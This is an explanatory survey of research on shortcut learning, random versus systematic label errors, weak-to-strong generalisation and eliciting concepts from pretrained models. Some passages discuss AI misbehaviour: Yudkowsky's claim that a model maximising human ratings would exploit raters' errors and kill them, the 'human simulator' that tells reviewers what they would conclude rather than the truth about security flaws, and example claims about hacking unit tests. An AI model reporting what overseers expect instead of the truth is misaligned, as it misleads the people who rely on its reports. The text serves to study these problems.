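Two theoretical papers from 2026 look more closely at how networks learn shortcuts during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a network trained on long lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a relation called XOR. Neither entry predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is a shortcut that matches the label in most examples, and the rest are random.

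The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each batch of examples. Every batch is new, so the network cannot memorise exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut's influence grows exponentially fast at first. Once that influence is large, most examples have little loss left, and the network almost stops learning XOR. As the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails. The same amount of data would be enough to learn XOR if the third entry were random.

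In the cow and camel example, cross-entropy makes each picture push on the model's answer in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong animal. This probability starts at 0.5 for all 1,000 pictures, and all of them push towards the shape rule, so the total push towards shape is 500. Once the model gives a probability of 0.95 to the animal that matches the background, the 950 ordinary pictures push with a strength of 0.05 each and the 50 exceptions with 0.95 each, so the total push towards shape falls by 81% to 95. The two groups push in opposite directions on the background rule, with a total of 47.5 each, so the model's reliance on background stops changing. With one exception in 1,000 pictures instead of 50, the push towards shape would be about 2 when the pushes on the background rule balanced.

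The exceptions therefore still favour shape, but weakly. The proof covers only the case where the exceptions' share shrinks towards zero as the lists get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with a fixed share, and when there were enough exceptions, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both groups correctly. The shortcut remained in a separate set of units.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, describe a second mechanism, which can outlast training. They analyse linear networks trained with squared error on data that form clusters, such as a large cluster of cows on grass and a small one of cows on sand. If the clusters' centres lie one unit from the origin and at right angles to each other, the trained network gives the feature of a cluster with share π of the data a weight of

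w = π / (σ² + π),

where σ² is the variance within clusters. The network also fits that feature at a speed proportional to σ² + π. The table applies these formulas to clusters with 95% and 5% of the data.

| Variance within clusters | Weight of the large cluster's feature | Weight of the small cluster's feature | How much faster the network fits the large cluster's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 16 times |
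| 1 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.9 times |

When the clusters are tight, the shortcut has much more weight early in training, but the other feature nearly matches it later. When the clusters are scattered, the shortcut keeps about ten times the weight of the other feature, because relying on any feature adds noise to every prediction and a small cluster gains too little from its feature to offset the noise.

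This result is compatible with the low bias that Hermann and colleagues measured in linear models, because they subtracted the reliance the best classifier would show. The weights in the table include that reliance, since they are the best linear fit to lopsided data.

Earlier work blamed the preference for shortcuts on cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a network for widening the margin between the right answer and the wrong one. Lim and colleagues show that the preference can remain even with a penalty on large outputs, so wide margins are not the only cause. Their formulas apply to linear networks, and the one for speed also assumes infinite width. They found a similar pattern in a pretrained ResNet-18, where the shortcut labels were easier to learn than the true ones, but they had chosen the shortcut labels based on the network's predictions, which makes the match less surprising.

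### Features that the network learns but does not use

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this on Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The background conflicts with the bird in 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, the same 5% as in the cow example. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a larger image classifier already pretrained on ImageNet, and measured its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background.

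The network scored 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. They also trained a network on data with no conflicting pictures. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% with the backgrounds in place and 94.0% on grey. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds caused them to misclassify many of them.

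The last layer of a classifier weights each of the network's features to produce an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced this layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They did the same for three other datasets.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Overall accuracy, before and after |
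|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Civil Comments | Mentions of identity | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Overall accuracy fell in all four cases, because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. A developer who used an ordinary test score to choose between the two versions would keep the one that relied more on the shortcut.

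The method needs someone to identify the shortcut and label which examples contain it, but later work has relaxed this requirement. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) retrain the last layer with more weight on examples that the original model predicts badly, many of which are exceptions to the shortcut. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports large gains using group labels only to choose between models. Retraining can even help when the held-out data have the same imbalance as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* tested one explanation for this, but its experiments did not support that explanation.

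A new last layer can't use a feature that the rest of the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck. A new last layer could identify the vehicle with high accuracy when the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training pictures, but not when the digit always matched.

Retraining only the last layer also had a limited effect on ImageNet classifiers, which tend to classify images by texture rather than shape. On pictures where the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

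Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond the last layer. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of image networks that shared some layers. The shared layers learned from data without the shortcut, while the remaining layers of one network learned from data with the shortcut. The researchers also reversed the roles, and compared the networks' errors to see how much each part contributed. No single part explained all the lost accuracy. Early layers mainly encoded the shortcut, while later ones mainly lost information about the intended feature.

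### What pretraining adds and fine-tuning keeps

Pretraining can give a network the intended feature before it is trained on any of the company's labels. ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, which probably helps explain why a network could recognise birds on a grey background after fine-tuning on data with no exceptions. Pretraining may also explain why RoBERTa did better than BERT on the HANS sentence pairs after the same training on MultiNLI.

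Fine-tuning can teach a shortcut to a model that already does the task well. In *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026), Sun and Troitskii added a marker to the start of every negative film review in a training set and to none of the positive ones. All the labels were correct. They then tested a small language model on reviews where the presence or absence of the marker matched the label, as it had in training, only half the time. The model classified about 87% of these reviews correctly before fine-tuning and about 51% afterward, little better than guessing.

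Sun and Troitskii also tried to remove more ordinary shortcuts after training. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, split it into components ordered by size, and kept only the largest 5% to 20%. Across three language models and four datasets, this cut the accuracy gap between examples where the shortcut works and where it fails by 23% to 68%, while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. The method needs no group labels, but the researchers used the measured gaps to pick the best cut-off for each case. Some of the improvement may come simply from moving the model back towards its pretrained state.

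A medical example shows why it matters whether fine-tuning removes a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia using how common it was there.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for a similar shortcut inside a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention heads to control how much information it draws from each patch. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one of the network's 144 heads put more than twice as much attention on the top-left corner as on the centre. Hospital systems often print text in that corner. When the researchers painted over it with realistic texture, the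 head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others.

The head already favoured the corner in 123 images when the network had only been pretrained on ImageNet, before any training on X-ray labels. After the researchers fine-tuned all the network's layers on X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of those images, and the total rose to 125. Muhumuza and Kalenzi take this as a sign that fine-tuning may strengthen the shortcut, but an increase of two images is too small to show that, and the average strength of the preference fell slightly.

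The experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning can leave an existing habit in place than that the habit affects diagnoses. The researchers fine-tuned on only 200 images, far fewer than a hospital would use. They also switched the head off in a separate X-ray classifier, which changed 4.9% of its predictions for the affected images and 5.2% for the others. Switching off three suspect heads together changed 9.8% of predictions for the affected images and 11.7% for the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network must carry the same information. A simpler explanation is that the diagnoses did not depend on the text. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could fine-tune one network on X-rays with the text and another on the same X-rays without it, then test both at a new hospital.

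### What more labels of the same kind can fix

Labelling 10,000 pictures from the same source instead of 1,000 would help the company in one way, because about 500 would contradict the background rule instead of 50, and 500 exceptions are harder for a network to memorise. The XOR simulations suggest that a network can eventually learn the intended rule if it trains on enough fresh examples and a large enough share of them are exceptions.

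With more pictures, the background will still match in 95% of them and be just as easy to detect. Once the network has learned the background rule, the push towards shape will still fall by 81%. If the company's photographers only visit pastures and deserts, there will be no exceptions, and even a million correct labels will fit both rules equally well. A test set from the same photographers will not reveal the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcuts rarely disappear as datasets grow, because large collections contain systematic patterns too.

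The company would do better to photograph 500 cows on beaches and camels in meadows than to label another 9,000 ordinary pictures. To do that, it first has to suspect that the network is using the background. People can easily think of grass as a cue, and a radiologist might notice text in the corner of an X-ray. But networks also use fine patterns that are almost invisible to people, and the company can't collect exceptions to a cue nobody has noticed.

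## Random and systematic labelling errors

All the labels on the cow and camel pictures were correct, but real datasets contain mistakes. The damage these mistakes do depends more on their pattern than on their number. A labelling error is *random* if nothing in the example predicts it, as when an annotator's finger slips. It is *systematic* if a model could predict it from the example, as when raters regularly mistake sarcastic insults for compliments.

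### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

Networks can tolerate a large number of random labelling errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on data in which wrong labels far outnumbered right ones. They included each training image once with its correct label, then added many copies with labels drawn at random. The test images all had correct labels.

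| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Share of labels that were right | Share for each wrong label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 handwritten digits) | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% |

For ImageNet, an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses.

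A digit drawn at random is right one time in ten, so 100 random labels include about ten right ones and about ten for each of the nine wrong digits. Adding the guaranteed correct label gives the right digit about 11 labels out of 101, while each wrong digit still has about ten. Wrong labels outnumber right ones by about 90 to 11, but the right digit is still the most common label.

This small lead is enough because a model minimizes cross-entropy loss by giving each label a probability equal to its frequency. The ideal classifier therefore gives the right digit a probability of 10.9% and each wrong digit 9.9%. Accuracy counts only the most probable label, so a classifier scores 100% if it always gives the right digit a slightly higher probability than any other.

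During training, the random labels push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the small surplus of correct labels adds up. Rolnick and colleagues tested this explanation on MNIST by replacing the random labels with their exact average effect, as if every training step used unlimited examples. Accuracy then did not fall, no matter how many random labels they simulated.

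Each training step uses a limited number of examples, so offsetting random errors takes more data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones (about 22,000 labels in total), and about 10,000 when each came with 50 (about 510,000 in total).

There is also a hard limit. Suppose annotators choosing among K labels are wrong with probability e, and every wrong label is equally likely. The right label then has probability 1 − e, and each wrong one has e/(K − 1). The right label is the most common as long as

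e < (K − 1)/K.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that when the error rate is below this limit, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, without any special treatment of the errors. The limit is 90% with ten labels, and 89.1% of the labels in the MNIST experiment were wrong. The limit is 50% with two labels, as when an annotator chooses between two chatbot responses.

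### When the wrong label is the usual one

Rolnick and colleagues also tried making some wrong digits more common than others, with 20 added labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its previous level until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is what guessing between them would give.

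The experiments did not test cases where the wrong label was more common than the correct one for the affected digit. In those cases, the loss is lowest when the network assigns a higher probability to the wrong digit, so with enough data it should misclassify nearly every image of the affected digit.

Their errors also depended only on which digit an image showed, so a badly written 7 was as likely to be mislabelled as a neat one. But people's mistakes are often concentrated on particular examples, which an error rate averaged over the whole dataset does not show.

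Suppose a tenth of the comments on a news site are sarcastic. Raters mislabel 80% of these and 2% of the others, so 9.8% of all labels are wrong. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over the comments, an ideal model would still choose the right label for every comment. But because the errors are concentrated in sarcastic comments, the model learns the raters' usual label for sarcasm and gets all of those comments wrong, or 10% of the total. Hiring more raters of the same kind would only reinforce this error.

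Systematic errors can do harm even when most labels are correct. If raters miss 30% of sarcastic insults, the model's most probable answer for a sarcastic insult is still "toxic", but its toxicity score drops from about 1 to 0.7. A publisher that hides comments scoring above 0.8 would then let all the sarcastic insults through.

### The claim that raters' errors are predictable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this problem affects human feedback in general. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that superhuman AI would kill everyone, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of people's ratings must therefore predict their errors too, so a model that learns faithfully from the ratings learns a wrong description of what people want.

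Yudkowsky argues that a system that perfectly learned human ratings and then perfectly maximised them would kill the people who gave them. Such a system would favour the cases that people mistakenly rate too highly.

The claim about learning follows from the loss formula if people's errors are systematic. The claim about death needs much more support. Real models learn ratings imperfectly, and developers limit how hard they optimise for those ratings, so we can't infer what happens in practice from an argument that assumes perfect learning and perfect maximisation.

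The MNIST results are consistent with the first part, though they may seem to contradict it. Labelling many 1s as 7s is a regular and easily described error, but it did little harm to accuracy until the wrong label was almost as common as the right one. The loss formula predicts this. A network trained on 1s with 20% of their labels changed to 7 should give "7" a probability of about 20% when shown a 1, but accuracy depends only on which label is most probable.

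If only the most common label mattered, accuracy should have stayed flat as Rolnick and colleagues added random labels, but on ImageNet it fell steadily. This was probably because the number of training examples was limited, since the fall disappeared on MNIST when the researchers simulated unlimited examples. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about random errors, but little about inputs that most people label incorrectly.

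### Reporting what a person would conclude

A model that reproduces people's errors is a *human simulator*. It reports what a human would conclude instead of what is true, which is what its developers wanted. The term comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which Paul Christiano and others asked how to elicit a superhuman model's latent knowledge, even under worst-case assumptions.

Suppose a company trains a model to say whether programs have security flaws. The reviewers who label the programs always miss one kind of flaw, which is the only flaw in 2% of the programs. A model that gives the true answer with 99% confidence contradicts the labels on those programs, and its average loss is about 0.10. A human simulator, which predicts the reviewers' labels, has a loss of about 0.01 at the same confidence. Training therefore favours the simulator, although the company wants the model that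 gives the true answer.

If none of the labelled programs contain the flaw that reviewers miss, both models have the same loss, so the labels do not favour either. The company could then get the model it wants, but it could not use its test set to confirm that.

A human simulator must predict which flaws reviewers will miss. A weak model may be unable to do this, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

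### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), tried to measure how serious this problem would be when people supervised models much more capable than themselves. They had no such models to test, as OpenAI's strongest was then GPT-4, so they used a small model in place of the people.

They first fine-tuned the small model, called the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for what the student could have achieved. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

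PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of ImageNet test pictures right. The student was a network that had learned from images without any labels. The researchers added a new last layer and trained only that layer. With correct labels it scored 63.7%, and with AlexNet's labels it scored 60.7%. The PGR is therefore

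(60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 58%.

The student was more accurate than its only source of labels. A larger student was even more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 41.5%.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a student that perfectly imitated its supervisor would have a PGR of zero. Weak-to-strong training therefore succeeds only to the extent that the student does not imitate its supervisor. Burns and colleagues say the student should learn what its supervisor intended without copying the supervisor's errors.

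Their main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

- On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was tiny, and often above 50% for the largest students.
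- On chess puzzles, it was above 40% for some pairs of similar size but close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It fell as the student grew.
- When the models learned to predict people's preferences between ChatGPT responses, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

The last task is the closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues did not know why and listed this as a question for future research.

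They improved the results on some tasks, but no single method worked on every task. On the language datasets, they added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On chess puzzles, they got better results by training a series of models, each slightly larger than the one that supplied its labels. On the preference data, they got better results by first training the student to predict the text of the responses, without showing it which ones people had preferred.

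Two remedies that target random errors did not help. A loss function designed to tolerate noisy labels did no better than cross-entropy. Adding random errors to the supervisor's labels made them harder for the student to imitate, especially early in training, but did not make the student more accurate in the end. We would expect both results if the supervisor's errors were mostly systematic.

### How many errors the students copied

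The paper's charts allow a rough estimate of how much students copied their supervisors' errors on the language tasks. A small supervisor was right about 60% of the time. A student agreed with it about 90% of the time when it was right and about 70% of the time when it was wrong, though the second figure varied greatly with the student's size. The student therefore rejected a correct label on 6% of all examples (0.6 × 10%) and agreed with a wrong one on 28% (0.4 × 70%). By this count, copying accounts for 28 of the student's 34 percentage points of error.

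This estimate is too high because it treats every shared error as a copied one. The tasks had only two possible answers, so whenever both models were wrong about an example, they gave the same answer. Some questions were hard for both models, and the student would have got some of them wrong even if trained on correct labels. When the two models were about the same size, they made very similar predictions, and most of that similarity can be explained without copying.

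Comparing the student with its ceiling gives a better estimate. On a subset of the language tasks, students trained on correct labels had an average accuracy of 82%, leaving 18 points of error. If that figure applies here, the weak labels account for about 16 of the student's 34 points of error, or nearly half. The same numbers give a PGR of (66 − 60) / (82 − 60) = 27%, close to the 25% that Burns and colleagues report for the widest gap in size. The estimate is approximate because it combines averages from different sets of tasks. Some of the 16 points may come from the student learning less from poor labels, rather than from copying particular errors.

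Changes in the student's accuracy during training are more direct evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Shared difficulty cannot explain this fall, because the student had already been more accurate. It seems to have learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later.

On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But the researchers needed correct labels to find that moment, and a company whose reviewers miss the same flaws every time would not have them. If a more capable student learns the errors sooner, stopping early may also limit what it can learn.

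In these experiments, larger students agreed with fewer of their supervisors' errors even though they had more capacity to learn them, which is the finding most favourable to optimists. Part of the trend would appear anyway, because a more capable student makes fewer mistakes of its own, so fewer can match its supervisor's. But the trend is still evidence against the idea that a stronger model will always copy its supervisor more.

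Burns and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to human supervisors. Their students were not pretrained to imitate small models, but language models are pretrained on vast amounts of human writing and may therefore predict human mistakes easily. The students had also probably seen people's solutions to similar tasks in pretraining, which could have made the right answers easier to find. The ImageNet experiment avoids this second problem because its student was pretrained without labels.

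### Errors of the same number but different kinds

To test how much the pattern of errors matters, Burns and colleagues created wrong labels themselves. They started with a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The student was a simple classifier that could use all the features, and the supervisors were classifiers that could use only some. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features.

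| Source of the errors | What the student achieved |
|---|---|
| A supervisor that the student could reproduce exactly | Hardly more accurate than the supervisor |
| Random changes to correct labels, with the same error rate | Much more accurate than its labels |
| A reproducible supervisor, plus random changes to its labels | About as accurate as the supervisor before the random changes |

In the experiment in the last row, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

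The researchers then returned to fine-tuning large language models, using several sets of labels with the same error rate as a weak model's labels but with errors in different places. One set had errors on the longest questions and another on the shortest. Others had errors where a strong model was least confident, or where it was most confident in the correct answer. The PGR varied greatly between sets. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than a weak model's natural errors, which makes sense because length is easy to detect. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

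A developer who knows only that 20% of the labels are wrong therefore can't tell how good the trained model will be. An audit should also record which examples have the wrong labels.

In the most extreme test, the researchers told the students in every prompt whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, then asked "What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, so the students gained almost nothing over their supervisors. With the extra reward for confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the students still improved noticeably on a few tasks.

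The added sentence is an extreme example of a shortcut, because it predicts every training label and is very easy to use. Real annotators' answers don't appear in the prompt, so a model usually has to work them out from the example. The result shows what can happen when predicting the supervisor is trivial, but not how close a model trained on human labels would be to that point.

### Which kind of error people make

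Human labels contain both random and systematic errors. In Chew and colleagues' analysis, the labels that annotators later rejected did not cluster on particular items. Slips like these are close to random, so training on enough labels should remove most of their effect.

This helps explain how BERT could predict the consensus emotions for Reddit comments better than most of the annotators could. But combining votes can't correct a misreading that most annotators share, and we can't detect one from the consensus.

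Other errors were clearly systematic, such as those made by toxicity raters who could not see the comment that a reply answered. Balagopalan and colleagues found extra rule violations when people only described an item's features, and these were also systematic errors, at least if the verdicts of people who had read the rule are taken as correct. Raters may also favour answers that agree with their own opinions, which would be another systematic error.

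These examples support the first part of Yudkowsky's argument, since the errors follow from what the annotators saw or were asked. They also show that developers can sometimes fix the causes of such errors. Showing annotators the earlier comment or asking them for a verdict is far easier than inventing a new training method.

A company could test for systematic errors by paying experts to relabel a random sample of a few thousand examples. It could then train a second model to predict, from the example alone, where the original annotators disagreed with the experts. If this model did better than chance on new examples, the errors would be at least partly systematic. The test can't find errors that the experts share, which is a serious limitation when a model works on problems that no expert can judge.

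### When a student can surpass its supervisor

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) shows that the improvement Burns and colleagues saw is possible in principle. It studies a simplified classification problem in which the student has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. "Benign overfitting" means that a model fits flawed training labels closely and still predicts new cases well. Because the student and teacher are idealised, the result can't show how often people's labelling errors are harmless in this way.

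Mathematical explanations of weak-to-strong training generally assume that the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making other errors. This assumption is consistent with the experiments on artificial errors, where the student improved least when the mistakes were easy to reproduce. It also implies that the improvement should disappear if a very capable student trains for long enough on a very weak supervisor's labels.

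One way to prevent this is to discard examples on which the supervisor is unsure, since their labels are the most likely to be wrong. This makes the remaining labels more accurate, but leaves easier and less varied questions. Burns and colleagues tested how much models can learn from easy questions by fine-tuning them on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, often on puzzles much harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language examples often did well, so how much leaving out hard cases hurts performance depends on the task.

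A student may also learn more about the right answers than its answers show. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong model on a weak model's labels, then used correct labels to train a simple classifier on the strong model's internal features. This classifier averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for one trained on the original pretrained model's features and 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the student's features, even though the student had learned to repeat some of the supervisor's mistakes.

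## Whether the model already has the intended concept

In weak-to-strong training, student models are often more accurate than the models that labelled their data, so some of their accuracy must come from another source, most likely pretraining. Pretraining exposes a language model to many arguments about what is true, rude or helpful before it is trained on any labels. If it has already learned the right concept, the labels only need to indicate which concept to use, and flawed labels may be good enough for that. Getting a model to use a concept it learned in pretraining is called *elicitation*.

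*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) is an early statement of this view. Wentworth observes that networks trained only to predict their data often develop a simple internal signal for "tree", such as the activity of one neuron. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that such networks will also have a simple internal representation of human values. If they do, a model trained on human feedback could score well by using that representation, without having to learn people's values from the feedback.

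Wentworth was much less confident about this second step, giving it a 10% to 20% chance. The labels have to be good enough to single out human values, but too noisy for the model to learn how annotators produce them, including their errors. If the model can learn that, it does better in training by simulating the annotators. This window "may not even exist", and if it does, collecting more labels could push a model out of it.

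### Pointing and teaching

If a model already has the intended concept, relatively few labels could be enough to identify it. Suppose the model learned a million candidate concepts in pretraining, including the intended one. A well-chosen yes-or-no label can halve the list, so 20 correct labels could be enough, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, each label carries only 0.28 bits of information instead of 1, and the model needs at least 72. This estimate doesn't apply to a model that has to build the concept from examples, because it has no such list to search.

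If labels only point to a concept the model already has, a few labels should produce most of the gain in accuracy, random mistakes should do little harm, and extra labels should soon stop helping. If labels teach the concept, accuracy should keep rising with their number and quality. Systematic errors are a problem in either case because they can point to the wrong concept.

Researchers have tested the two views by putting labelled examples in a model's prompt, without training it. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, describe a 2022 experiment in which randomly drawn labels worked almost as well as the real ones. Later studies found that random labels reduced performance more on some tasks and in longer prompts. But for emotions and moral judgements, Chochlakis and colleagues report that models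 seem to ignore almost all the information in the labels.

Swapping the labels consistently, so that every positive review is called negative, is a harder test. A model that only recognises a familiar task should keep using the labels' usual meanings. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small language models cannot learn the swapped labels. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested learned swaps such as exchanging "hate" and "non-hate". The same model probably both recognises familiar tasks and learns new ones, since *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two processes to different attention heads.

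Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information a pretrained model needs for a new task. They define a task's complexity as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ.

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the shortest one, so the researchers report the shortest they found. Without help, their pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text, raised the largest model to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program the size of a photo file, and a smaller model needed about six gigabytes to reach its best score. Pointing to an ability the model already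 has seems to account for much of the improvement here, but not all of it.

Labels can also teach one part of a task and leave another unspecified. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 sums in which the answer was both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. On new sums where the two rules gave different answers, the model used the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35%. The examples had taught it the arithmetic but not which number to use. When they used a sentence specifying the number in the same contrastive training as in their toxicity experiment, the model gave the intended answer 96% to 100% of the time.

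### Labels that the model writes itself

If the model already has the concept, people may not need to supply any labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which takes a set of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct", and searches for an internally coherent set of true-or-false labels for them.

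*Mutual predictability* measures how well the labels fit together. The method hides one label, shows the pretrained model all the other labelled claims and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims).

The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model can recognise.

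*Logical consistency* rules out labels that are easy to predict but useless, such as "true" for everything. I(D) counts contradictions, for example when two different answers to the same problem are both labelled true. The overall score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of predictability and usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
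2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and the same is true of claims 3 and 4. The table shows scores for four possible labellings, calculated with invented probabilities and α = 50.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | αP(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
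|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first labelling is the intended one. The second is just as orderly, but it fits the word "harmful" instead of "harmless", so a model that knows what "harmless" means should find it less likely. The third mixes the two. (The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, which is why I(D) is 4 in the last row.)

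With these numbers, "all true" gets the best score despite its contradictions. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising U(D) alone left many contradictions, so their search repairs them as it goes:

1. It labels a few claims at random, typically eight, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keeps the pair with the highest score.
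4. It accepts the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls by d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually drops.

The last rule lets the search recover from a bad start. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted when T is 10, but only a 0.7% chance when T is 1. The search can also return to a claim and correct its label. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

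### How the model's labels compared with people's

Wen and colleagues used the finished labels to fine-tune or prompt Llama models on four tasks. The first was to judge whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct. The second was to judge whether answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were true. The third was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses from the Alpaca dataset, and the fourth was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written.

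| Task | Accuracy with gold labels | With crowd workers' labels | With GPT-4o's labels | With ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The gender task is the best evidence that a model can be more accurate than its human labellers. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the correct answers did not depend on annotators' opinions. Five human annotators were right on only 60% of test pairs and 53.8% of training pairs, so training labels from them would have been barely better than chance. The model reached about 80% accuracy without their labels.

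In the Alpaca experiment, the gold labels were majority votes of four people, while each crowd label in the training data came from one person. ICM therefore did better at predicting a majority vote, which is still a human judgement. The model may just have been less erratic than individual annotators, without being better at judging what is helpful.

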